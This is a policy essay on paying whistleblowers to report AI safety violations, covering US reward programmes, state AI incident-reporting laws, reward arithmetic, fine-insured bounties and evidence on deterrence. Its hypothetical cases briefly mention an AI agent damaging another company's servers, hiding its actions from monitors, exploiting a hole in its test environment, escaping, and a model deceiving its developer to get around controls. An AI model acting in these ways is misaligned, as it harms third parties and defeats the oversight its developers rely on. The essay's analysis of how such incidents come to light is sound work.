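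The SEC can also punish a company for discouraging people from talking to the agency, even if the company committed no fraud. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements. It is unclear whether the SEC took any action.

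Earlier cases suggest that the complaint had a sound legal basis. In September 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that restricted what employees could disclose. That same month, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. Only the D. E. Shaw penalty was large enough to trigger an SEC award. Reporting such an agreement exposes a barrier to speaking, which may help colleagues come forward later, but it does not reveal a dangerous model.

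### The unreported accident

Case (a), in which an agent damages a third party's systems and the developer stays silent, looks as if it should break the state reporting rules, but it probably doesn't. Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", which the state laws define in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
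- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Ordinary damage to another company's servers does not meet any of the first three definitions. The fourth might apply if the agent hid its actions from the developer's monitors. It is less likely to apply if the agent simply found a hole in its test environment. It also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face breach qualified.

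The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar threshold, and the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it might not cover an experimental model that the company used only internally.

The SEC's four-day rule would not help much either, because it concerns a listed company's own systems and data. If the victim were a listed company, it might have to disclose the attack, while the developer that caused it could stay silent. A relator could sue the developer only if the developer had sold the government a product and made a false statement about such incidents. So in the United States, insiders and outsiders often could not earn a reward for reporting the accident they are most likely to notice.

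### The withheld result

How the law applies to case (b) depends on whether the company has released the model. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it leaves out a test showing that the model gives expert help with biological weapons, the summary probably doesn't comply, and the company may also have made a misleading statement. The company can redact details to protect public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. So it could keep dangerous instructions secret while still disclosing that the test found a problem.

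The company might argue that its result does not count because the law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. It could claim, for example, that the model had only repeated what textbooks contain. Deciding whether that was true would take an expert in biology as well as a lawyer.

If the model stays inside the company, California requires no public report, and the developer's confidential summaries to the state have to cover only catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". A company could argue that it may omit the result of a biological weapons test because the test measures what customers might do after a release and is little evidence of the risk from its own engineers using the model to write code. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report dangerous test results whether or not they released the model.

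A reward is available today only if the withheld test result made a company's statement to a government customer or investor false. An employee who knew of the result would have the strongest claim if the company had assured a federal agency in writing that its tests had not found the capability that the result showed.

### The skipped test

Premise 2 holds most clearly for case (c). A large developer that promises a test in its framework and never runs it has failed to comply with the framework. That failure has been a violation in California since January 2026, and will become one in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois a year later. Stating that it had run the test would be a second violation, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

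The main difficulty is proving that the company promised the test in its framework. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read a sentence OpenAI had written. A company can use ambiguous wording to defend a decision it has already made, then publish a clearer but weaker version. An employee who wants to report a skipped test therefore has reason to keep a copy of the public framework as it stood when the company made the decision.

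In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so skipping an essential test could break the law even if the company had never promised to run it. In the United States, the Illumina case suggests that an employee could earn a reward for reporting a skipped test by showing that the company had falsely told a federal customer that it met a safety standard.

### The undiscovered capability

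In case (d), where the developer honestly ran the tests it promised but missed something, it has usually broken no American law. The state laws punish companies for hiding what they know or breaking their promises, and this developer did neither. The exception is when a developer's framework promises to search for a particular kind of danger and its search is too poor to fulfill that promise.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to evaluate their most capable models using methods that reflect the state of the art. A company that used outdated tests could break this rule without knowing what its model could do. The duty of care in the Senate draft might work similarly.

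The False Claims Act covers some cases in which a company avoids learning about a danger. Suppose managers suspect that a model could help people build weapons, and they cancel the test so that they can tell a federal customer they know of no such danger. The Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so their failure to test would not be a defence. An employee who had kept the message cancelling the test could bring a qui tam suit without knowing whether the model could help people build weapons.

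## How large a reward would have to be

An employee who can prove a violation still has to decide whether to report it. Premise 3 is that the reward outweighs the cost of reporting, and simple arithmetic shows how large the fine behind the reward would have to be. Someone who cares only about money will report if

p × s × F > C

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, s is the share of the fine that the employee receives, F is the fine, and C is what the employee expects to lose by reporting.

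### What a $1 million fine can buy

California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation. An award programme that paid 10 to 30 percent, as the SEC's does, would pay an employee $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum fine for one violation. But if legislators also copied the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million in sanctions, that employee would get nothing.

Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million by reporting, about as much as Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If the engineer has an even chance of success and would receive 20 percent of the fine, the expected reward is a tenth of the fine. To cover the loss, the fine must exceed $20 million, 20 times California's maximum. Raising the engineer's share would not make California's maximum large enough, since even an engineer who received the whole fine would need it to exceed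 $4 million.

At the same odds and share, a much smaller fine would cover the losses of someone on an ordinary salary. A typical False Claims Act whistleblower in Dey and colleagues' study would lose roughly $135,000, with about $75,000 from a year without work and about $60,000 from a decade of lower earnings. A fine of $1.35 million would cover that.

At the other extreme, Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. To compensate someone who would lose such an offer by reporting, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. A programme might do better by targeting people who see the same evidence but earn much less, such as contractors and the security staff who handle incidents.

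Fines can add up if a developer breaks the law repeatedly. In California, proof of one skipped test would not give an engineer enough reason to report it, but proof of 20 separate violations might. A single European fine of €300 million would be large enough if the EU AI Act gave a share to the person who reported the violation.

### Anonymity, job protection and conscience

The engineer's $20 million threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions behind it.

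| Change to the example | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| The engineer receives 30 percent of the fine | $13.3 million |
| The chance of a sanction rises to 90 percent | $11.1 million |
| Job protection halves the loss | $10 million |
| Anonymity cuts the chance of suffering the loss to one in four | $5 million |
| The engineer would give up $1.5 million to do the right thing | $5 million |
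| The award takes five years, and the engineer discounts it by 5 percent a year | $25.5 million |
| The engineer has $3 million in total and dislikes risk | $40 million |

The last row assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the engineer. Reporting leaves them with $1 million without an award, so an even chance of an award makes reporting worthwhile only if the award would bring them to at least $9 million. Most people dislike risk, so the basic formula probably understates the fine needed.

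Anonymity and job protection together would reduce the expected loss to $250,000. If the engineer would accept a loss of more than $150,000 for the sake of conscience, the reward has to cover less than $100,000, which a $1 million fine can fund. Small fines can therefore support useful rewards, as long as the law has removed most of the expected loss from speaking and sets no SEC-style threshold for awards.

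If 40 people know about the unreported accident in case (a), an engineer who reports anonymously might put the chance of being exposed at 10 percent, so a fine of just over $2 million would be enough. For one of the six people who saw the withheld result in case (b), the chance might be 70 percent, so the fine would have to exceed $14 million.

Offering money could also weaken people's moral motives for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence on whether they displace moral motives is conflicting. If they do, small rewards are the most dangerous. If an expected payment of $50,000 makes an employee feel like a paid informer, it might remove moral motivation equivalent to $150,000. The employee would then be less willing to speak than before. A payment of several million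 dollars would outweigh the same effect.

### Givati's theory of the best reward

A reward large enough to make someone talk may still be bad policy. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Yehonatan Givati (2016) looked for the best reward for society. In his model, an employer decides whether to break the law and an employee decides whether to report it. Reporting harms the employee personally. The employee can also accuse an innocent employer, with some chance of success.

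The reward has to attract enough reports to make skipping safety tests unprofitable. As a simplified example, suppose that skipping a test saves a developer $5 million and the fine is $20 million. The developer will run the test only if skipping it raises the chance of a fine by more than 25 percentage points. If the fine is $10 million, the increase has to be more than 50 points, so the government must pay larger rewards to attract more reports. Givati (2017) therefore concludes in *Of Snitches and Riches* that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law usually punishes them less.

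If the fine is $1 million and skipping the test saves $5 million, a developer that expects to be caught every time will still skip it. A bounty might then reveal each skipped test without preventing any of them, so Beri and Baker recommend raising the sanctions as well as paying a share of them as bounties.

The best reward also rises with how much the employee would lose by reporting. Givati suggests that young employees at a start-up may need a larger reward than employees about to retire from a car manufacturer, because they have more future earnings to lose. Most AI researchers are in a similar position to the start-up employees. The three factors in Givati's model are the offender's gain, the reporter's loss and the chance that a report succeeds. He found that none of the factors in the SEC's rules for setting awards corresponded to these. An AI programme that copied those rules could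 therefore pay the same percentage to a researcher whose career ended because they reported as to someone who had nothing to lose.

When reporting would harm the whistleblower very severely, Givati's best reward drops to zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to ruin the person who reports it. This makes sense for minor paperwork offences but is much less convincing for a concealed danger to thousands of lives, where the harm from silence could be far greater than the harm of losing a career.

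False reports have a similar effect. In the $20 million example, if innocent developers have a 10 percent chance of being fined, the chance for guilty ones must exceed 35 percent, because obeying the law no longer guarantees that a company avoids a fine. A larger reward can restore the difference between the two chances by bringing in more true reports. But it also tempts more people to lie, and once false reports succeed often enough, the best reward is again zero. Beri and Baker conclude that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them lead to penalties.

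Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, argue that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying, and that reward programmes fail where courts make too many mistakes. For AI, this favours large rewards for violations that investigators can check against records, such as a missed reporting deadline or a test with no results. It is riskier to offer the same sum for a disputed judgment about how dangerous a model is.

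Large rewards may also change whom employees tell first. In a model by Iwasaki (2018), as the reward for reporting outside the company grows, internal reports first become more common, then fall to zero. A modest reward presumably gives managers a reason to listen before the employee goes elsewhere, but a very large one gives the employee a strong financial reason not to tell them first. Losing internal reports would matter in AI safety because a manager who hears about a skipped test before a release can still run it in time.

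### Keeping the reward below the fine

Beri and Baker also say the reward must be smaller than the fine. If a $10 million fine led to a $12 million reward, a developer and an employee could stage a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the extra $2 million. Grunewald calculates that with awards of 10 to 30 percent, the same plot would recover only $1 million to $3 million of the $10 million. An employee could still profit by secretly causing a violation that the employer has to pay for, but Grunewald knows of no case in which anyone did this under a successful reward programme.

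But a low reward tempts both sides to make a private deal. *The Catches*, part of the Extinction Bounties website, which promotes bounties against catastrophic risks, gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model, where the person who discovers it could claim $10 million. If the laboratory offers that person $15 million for silence, both do better than if the case went to court.

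An employer can make this kind of payment without calling it a bribe, for example through a promotion or a generous retention bonus. Silence would cost more to buy if the employee's share were larger. It would also cost more if several people knew the secret, because the company would have to pay all of them and none could guarantee that the others would stay quiet.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

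The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the export-control bill that Grunewald supports, comes closest to creating a bounty for an AI-related violation. Tips would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) describes the House version as paying 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected.

The Senate passed its version on 20 May 2026, according to the U.S. Congress' official record. A month earlier, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1, according to WTFVote, a website that tracks legislation. WTFVote lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. It is unclear whether the House has acted on it since.

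Rewards for reporting smuggling could easily be large enough to satisfy the formula. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, and Grunewald notes that several smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. A $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. With a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent share of the fine, the expected reward would be $20 million, ten times what the engineer in the example stood to lose.

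The fine is large because it grows with the price of the chips. An AI safety law could similarly tie its fines to what a model cost to train. A 2 percent fine on a $1 billion training run would be $20 million.

The programme would use fines to pay for the work that is supposed to produce them, but Grunewald thinks it could still get started because BIS already collects fines. The median annual total since 1996 is $13 million, adjusted for inflation, and in some years it has been hundreds of millions. A fund for AI safety tips would have no such existing fines to draw on because the state AI laws are too new, so a legislature would probably have to fund its first few years.

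His most serious concern is that many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalise them, and they may be unable to pay, so their employees would have little reason to report. He replies that many other violators are large firms with a substantial presence in the United States. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million are also easier to collect from, although a small company training a dangerous model could be as hard to collect from as the resellers.

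How quickly an award is paid also matters. Grunewald doubts that insiders will risk their careers if they have to wait a decade for an award. To avoid such delays, BIS would need more investigators. BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia when he wrote in June 2025.

### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker's proposed office would cover violations of AI regulation more generally. They take the SEC's 10 to 30 percent as a starting point but suggest a higher share for AI unless the sanctions are already large enough. If the engineer in the example received half the fine instead of a fifth, the minimum fine would fall from $20 million to $8 million, which is still far above what the American state laws allow for one violation.

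Their other recommendations would do more for someone whose company faces a small fine. The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and would need strong cybersecurity to keep the sender's identity secret. The law would ban retaliation, and ideally officials would look for it rather than wait for complaints. People threatened with violence could enter witness protection. Foreign workers could get S visas, which the United States gives to people who help with criminal investigations. That could matter to a researcher whose right to live in the country depends on the employer they are reporting.

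An advice service would help people decide whether they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Advice changes an employee's estimate of p, the chance that a report succeeds. For an engineer who wrongly thinks this chance is 10 percent, the fine would have to be $100 million to make reporting worthwhile, compared with $20 million for one who knows it is 50 percent. Good advice would also discourage people with weak evidence from reporting.

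Beri and Baker point out that a very generous programme could backfire politically, because AI companies might become more hostile to regulation or cite the programme as a reason to refuse audits. They suggest starting with a narrow set of laws and expanding later. They would also consider excluding auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find violations. The drawback of a gradual start is that employees may judge the whole scheme by its first few small awards.

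### How fine-insured bounties would work

Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounty would change the whole system of punishment so that large fines were normal and somebody could always pay them. Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at the harm an offence causes divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If concealing an accident does $10 million of harm and bounty hunters prove one case in four, the fine is $40 million plus enforcement costs. If the offender confesses quickly, the fine is smaller and nobody receives a bounty.

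The government sets the bounty separately. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* suggests that it could rise with the time since the offence, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones eventually attract more effort. This would suit hidden failures, because the bounty would keep rising until somebody revealed the failure. Someone who knew they alone had the evidence could wait for a larger bounty, but each additional person with access to it would make waiting riskier.

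Compulsory insurance ensures that the fine gets paid. An insurer must prove that it can cover a client's fines, and Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* adds that the insurer could drop a client only at a known renewal date. The insurer and client agree on the premium, how closely the insurer may monitor the client, and what the client must not do. An AI developer's insurer might require access to test records and raise the premium if a promised test was missing.

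One objection is that insurance makes breaking the law cheaper for the client. A reader of Hanson's proposal warned that people would treat premiums as a cost of doing illegal business. Hanson's scheme depends on the insurer noticing bad behaviour and charging for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats insurers' effort as varying with the type of client and risk. Insurers would have little experience pricing fines over AI safety, and a developer could hide a test from its insurer just as it could from a regulator.

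### Hush money and false accusations

Hanson expects the fine to be much larger than the bounty, which again creates a motive to pay hush money. In this case the insurer would pay it, because the insurer also pays the fine. Hanson gives several reasons such deals would be difficult: another hunter might find the same evidence, the person asking for money might be bluffing or secretly recording the conversation, and a blackmailer can always demand more later.

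Where the gap between fine and bounty is large, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But then hunters could not warn an insurer about an offence before it happened. A hunter who learned that a developer planned to skip a test next week would do better to wait until it did and then claim the bounty. Hanson accepts this loss because he thinks insurers will usually see trouble coming first. For AI it could be a serious flaw, since the warning might be worth far more than the fine.

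Hunters might also invent evidence. In his slides, Hanson's answer is "Keep courts skeptical", and in his original post he proposes making hunters pay for harm they cause while pursuing people. Extinction Bounties argues that hunters have little reason to bring baseless claims because they earn nothing without a conviction. That is only partly true when bounties are large, because a weak accusation with a 5 percent chance of earning $10 million is worth $500,000 on average, which could cover the cost of bringing it.

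Insurance would help innocent people defend themselves. Hanson notes that if a wealthy insurer backed every defendant, accusers could no longer win by threatening to run up costs. Extinction Bounties predicts that insurance would protect ordinary software engineers from false claims that they are advancing unsafe AI, but that premiums would rise sharply for clients who behave suspiciously. An engineer could therefore pay higher premiums because of an accusation that never reached court.

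### Bounties against AI development

The AI version began with a much smaller fine. In *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, the state of Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and pays the money to whoever turned them in. The author chose the sum arbitrarily and would prefer a higher one. An informer collects a fine for each colleague, so the reward grows with the size of the team and large secret projects become hard to sustain. People with a history of buying the processors used for AI might pay higher insurance premiums, as careless drivers do.

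This plan punishes AI development itself, whether or not anyone has hidden a safety failure. A legislature could use the same system to fine only concealment. That would keep the advantage of large teams without threatening researchers who report their results honestly.

Extinction Bounties restricts fine-insured bounties to a few technologies that could end civilisation. It considers such bounties too powerful for everyday offences, where people benefit from warnings and discretion. It also acknowledges that huge fines for badly defined offences could frighten researchers away from valuable work, including work on AI safety.

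Hanson's formula is impractical at this scale. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million and multiplies this by 8.2 billion people. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means $82 billion of expected harm, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means $82 trillion. The site concedes that these sums are far too large to impose on anyone.

The site's alternative is a fine of perhaps $1 million that hunters can claim repeatedly, possibly for each person and each day. It is probably right that this would frighten most individuals, who have other career options. A company with billions of dollars might tolerate the fines for a while, but repetition would greatly increase what an informer could earn. At $1 million a day, the total would reach the engineer's $20 million threshold after 20 days. California or New York could do something similar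 by stating that each day of concealment is a separate violation.

The site is less clear about who would pay. Extinction Bounties names guaranteed collection through an insurer as one of the scheme's main strengths. But its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests that making the whole population buy insurance would be excessive, leaves open whether software engineers should have to, and proposes jail for people who run out of money. Jail may deter them but wouldn't fund the bounty, so without compulsory insurance, a hunter who exposes a poor offender could receive very little.

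### Harms too large to insure

Some disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so even an insured company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that point.

Hanson's *Foom Liability* ("foom" is a nickname for AI rapidly becoming very powerful) proposed making developers liable even if they had been careful, adding extra damages when offenders often escape liability, and requiring insurance when the harm could exceed a developer's wealth. A response of the same name on the forum LessWrong suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. At $10 million per death, even $100 billion would cover only 10,000 deaths.

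LawAI describes a way around the limit. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court can add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger, while the company can still pay. If an escaped agent did $1 million of damage but could have shut down hospitals across a country, the developer might owe $50 million.

In an ordinary lawsuit the victim would receive that money, which gives victims a strong reason to find out whose agent attacked them but gives employees no reason to tell them. A statute could give employees a reason by setting a fine on the same principle and paying part of it to whoever revealed the near miss.

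### Fixed rewards where there is no fine

These percentages yield no reward if the developer has broken no law, because F is then zero. A public or philanthropic fund could instead offer a fixed reward, R. The employee would compare the expected loss with q × R, where q is the chance that the fund accepts the report. If q is 80 percent, the engineer who expects to lose $2 million needs a reward of more than $2.5 million.

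Fixed bounties for enforcement are an old idea in economics, and Hanson's *Work In Progress with Abstracts* credits Gary Becker and George Stigler with proposing one for each conviction. Paying without a conviction is less common. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (Lockhart, 2025) describes a discretionary model in which a regulator can reward information that did not lead to a successful prosecution, but most countries that pay whistleblowers for reporting economic crime have chosen schemes like the SEC's.

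The cost would be modest by government standards. Ten awards a year of $2.5 million each would come to $25 million, about an eighth of the budget Grunewald gives for BIS, plus the cost of checking the reports. The fund could pay within months, since it would not need to wait for a court case and appeals. It could also pay for reports of early warning signs.

These rewards would be less attractive if the fund had discretion over the amount, because an employee would have to give up a career before learning how much the fund would pay. A published price list would help. For example, the fund might offer $3 million for an unreported test result showing that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, and $500,000 for a concealed escape that did no damage. The fund would need to set the money aside in advance so that a new government or donor could not cancel the promise.

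A fixed reward also breaks the rule that the reward should stay below the fine. If there is no fine, a start-up could build a dangerous model on purpose, have an employee report it and share the reward. A large developer would lose far more in reputation than it could gain this way, so the fund could limit the largest rewards to reports about large developers. It should also refuse to pay anyone who helped create the danger in order to report it.

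A philanthropic fund cannot override confidentiality agreements, so a developer might accuse it of buying trade secrets. It would be safer if the employee gave the evidence to a government agency and the fund paid once the agency confirmed that the danger was real and previously unreported. Agencies usually say little about tips, so they would need a rule allowing them to give the fund this confirmation.

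For the undiscovered capability in case (d), the main cost is the search. A team that spends $200,000 on testing and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding something important would need a prize of more than $4 million to expect a profit, over 100 times the $35,000 that Anthropic offers for its most valuable jailbreaks. If the fund paid $150,000 of the testing costs in advance, a prize of just over $1 million would be enough. Such grants would also open the work to testers who could not afford 19 failed searches for every success.

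## What reward programmes have recovered and uncovered

Premise 4 is that payment brings true reports that would not otherwise come. Supporters of bounties usually defend it by citing the billions of dollars that American reward programmes recover. These sums show that paid whistleblowers can win large cases, but not that the frauds would have stayed hidden without the rewards.

### The False Claims Act's record year

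In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits produced more than $5.3 billion of this. The other $1.5 billion came from cases the government started itself, according to the law firm Steptoe. The previous record was $6.1 billion, in 2014.

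Relators filed 1,297 new suits during the year, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 matters of its own. Comparing these counts makes private enforcement look more productive than it is, because anyone with a lawyer can file a suit, whereas officials open a matter only when they think something is worth investigating. Few of the new suits can have contributed to that year's recoveries, since the median suit took about two and a half years from filing to closure (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*).

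The $6.8 billion also includes a lot of money that the government may never receive. According to the law firm Covington, six cases made up nearly 60 percent of the total. Three of them were judgments on appeal in January 2026, together worth more than $2.8 billion. The largest was $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over its marketing of HIV drugs. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, says in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* only that it is "hopeful that these numbers hold".

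Without the three judgments, the total would be about $4 billion, which is well short of a record but still more than in 2024. The 2024 total was about $3.1 billion, judging by the 119 percent increase reported in the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

Payments to relators fell by 31 percent, to $330 million. This was about 6 percent of the qui tam total, although the law entitles successful relators to at least 15 percent. The National Law Review calls the gap unexplained and suggests that some shares may not be final. The appeals probably explain much of the gap, since relators cannot collect a share of money that defendants have not paid.

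More than $2.2 billion of the total came from cases that the government had declined to join. In health care, relators recovered slightly more in those cases than in the ones the government joined, which had happened only once before, in 2022. The $2.2 billion appears to include the Janssen judgment, so most of it depends on one appeal. If the sums survive, they are good evidence for letting relators continue alone, because officials had passed over some very valuable cases. Historically, the government had joined most successful suits, including 79 percent of those in Leder-Luis's data on nearly 6,000 suits filed up to 2012.

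The same data show that a few very large cases have always dominated recoveries. The average successful suit brought in $17.5 million, but half brought in $1.3 million or less, and the median payment to a relator was $228,750. An AI engineer who expected to lose $2 million by speaking up would need a far larger payment than the typical relator gets.

Hardly any of the money has come from cases like those an AI whistleblower might bring. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the 2025 total. Cybersecurity settlements, such as Illumina's, came to about $52 million, less than 1 percent of the total, although Covington notes that this was triple the 2024 amount.

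### A sharp fall in SEC awards

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), down from more than $255 million to 47 people the year before (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). In 2023 it awarded $600 million (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*).

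The average award fell from about $5.4 million in 2024 to about $1.25 million in 2025, while the number of recipients barely changed. A single case can cause a swing of this size, as one award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total.

The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links the 2025 decline to slower enforcement at an agency that had lost 17 percent of its staff and was changing its priorities. The fund that pays whistleblowers ended the year with $318 million, so a shortage of award money cannot be the reason. Awards for AI tips could fall in the same way if a new administration lost interest in pursuing developers.

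Bullock and Arnold (2025) report in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the SEC's programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion in total to 444 people by mid-2025. That is an average of about $5 million each.

The SEC's annual totals do not separate tips that reveal hidden frauds from tips that help prove suspected ones, so individual awards are more informative about what the tips added. In 2025 one person received about $2 million for information that caused the SEC to open an investigation into an ongoing fraud, which may have been hidden until then. Another made a suspected fraud easier to prove by helping staff understand complicated transactions in an investigation that was already under way, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any from the offender.

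### Why recoveries do not measure discovery

Suppose a programme collects $100 million from ten frauds after paid tips. If auditors and journalists would have exposed six of them within a year anyway, the tips uncovered only four and sped up the discovery of the other six. Some of the tipsters behind those four might also have reported them without being paid.

If the programme deters other companies from fraud, there are fewer frauds to report and recoveries fall, so the programme appears to be failing even though it is preventing fraud. It can also appear to be succeeding when fraud becomes more common, because recoveries rise.

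The size of a recovery also depends on how much money the government lost, which has little to do with how well the offender hid the misconduct. A billing trick that half an industry knows about can lead to a billion-dollar settlement, while exposing a closely guarded secret may recover almost nothing.

To find out what payment adds, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Dyck and colleagues tried to do this by comparing health care with other industries, but their sample included fewer than ten employee whistleblowers in health care. Later studies have used much larger samples.

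### Do larger rewards bring better cases?

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, took advantage of the fact that qui tam suits pay better in some parts of the United States than in others. They identified three appeals court rulings that made suits more lucrative in the courts below them:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a case it had declined to join. Relators could then offer a defendant wider protection from future claims in return for more money.
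- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed relators to claim more than the damages they had alleged in their first complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit upheld penalties far larger than the government's loss.

The study covered 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. It measured how much suits changed in the affected district courts after each ruling, then subtracted the change in other courts over the same period. This removes any national trend, such as growing public awareness of the law.

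The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The average district court received fewer than three a year, so this is about one extra suit per court every five years. Justice Department investigations lasted 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent.

Dey and colleagues conclude that larger rewards do not mainly attract worthless claims. They interpret the longer investigations as a sign that the new information was valuable, since officials can drop a weak case quickly. They also checked whether the Justice Department had become more active in those places. Cases it started without a whistleblower increased less, which suggests that the rulings had changed whistleblowers' behaviour.

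The evidence that rewards brought more suits is stronger than the evidence that the additional suits were good ones, although research on state laws has found no increase in the number of suits where the incentives were higher. More cases could have settled after the Ninth Circuit's ruling even if their quality had stayed the same, because the ruling removed an obstacle to settling. The researchers point out that the ruling also gave the Justice Department a reason to join more cases, to stop relators and defendants from making deals at the government's expense. A company that faces larger penalties also has more reason to settle a doubtful claim.

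Employees in the affected courts were no less likely to have reported the problem internally before suing, which is reassuring for AI companies. Much larger rewards could still end internal reporting, as Iwasaki's model predicts.

Dey and colleagues also estimate that the average relator could expect a reward of about $140,000, after allowing for the high chance of failure. That is close to the roughly $135,000 that a typical whistleblower in their data would lose. But most relators get nothing and the successful ones wait about four years, so someone who dislikes risk would still need another reason to sue.

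The rulings raised existing rewards, so they cannot show what happens when a government offers money for the first time, as an AI programme would.

### Deterrence in Medicare

Leder-Luis tried to measure how much Medicare fraud whistleblowers prevented. He studied four groups of successful suits that produced a total of $1.9 billion in settlements. For each group, he estimated what Medicare would have spent on the disputed type of care if nobody had sued, using other types of care or other hospitals where spending had followed a similar path. He counted the difference between this estimate and actual spending over the next five years as the saving.

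| What the whistleblowers alleged | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to claim extra payments for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Hospitals kept spine patients overnight without need | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need to stay | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

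The total saving is $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements. Leder-Luis estimates that the government spent less than $108.5 million on all health-care whistleblower suits in 2018, so the suits would be well worth the money even if they saved only a small fraction of that total.

But the suits over hospitals' extra payments account for more than 90 percent of the savings. The other three groups saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of almost $1 billion. The Botox suits saved nothing, because regulators approved the drug for migraine about two months after the settlement and doctors kept prescribing it.

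The $17.5 billion estimate for the extra payments also assumes that they would have kept rising for five years if whistleblowers had not sued the hospital chain Tenet in November 2002. The payments had reached more than $500 million a month by then, and they fell by more than half afterwards. If spending in all four groups had stayed level instead, the total saving would be $5.56 billion. The formula that hospitals were exploiting applied only until 2004, so a change in the rules may explain part of the fall, although the suits may have helped prompt that change.

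Even on the cautious estimate, deterrence was worth nearly three times the settlements, so recoveries understate what these suits achieved. However, the suits were some of the largest successes in the history of the law, and typical suits probably deter less. Leder-Luis also measured the effect of particular suits, not of having a reward law. If government auditors would have caught the same hospitals a year later, some of the benefit came from catching them sooner.

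### Deterrence in company accounts

Two studies looked for deterrence across groups of companies, using scores that estimate from a company's published accounts how likely it is to be misstating them. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that whistleblowers could already report under state reward laws, for instance because a state pension fund owned their shares, with companies that had not faced such laws. Fraud scores for the companies new to such laws fell by up to 22 percent after the SEC's programme took effect, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. In a separate analysis, Lee estimated that state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect, according to the same article.

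This approach covers companies that never appear in a lawsuit, but a score is only a prediction. A company that fears whistleblowers might alter the figures that look suspicious while continuing the fraud, and its score would still improve.

### Whistleblowers and the size of penalties

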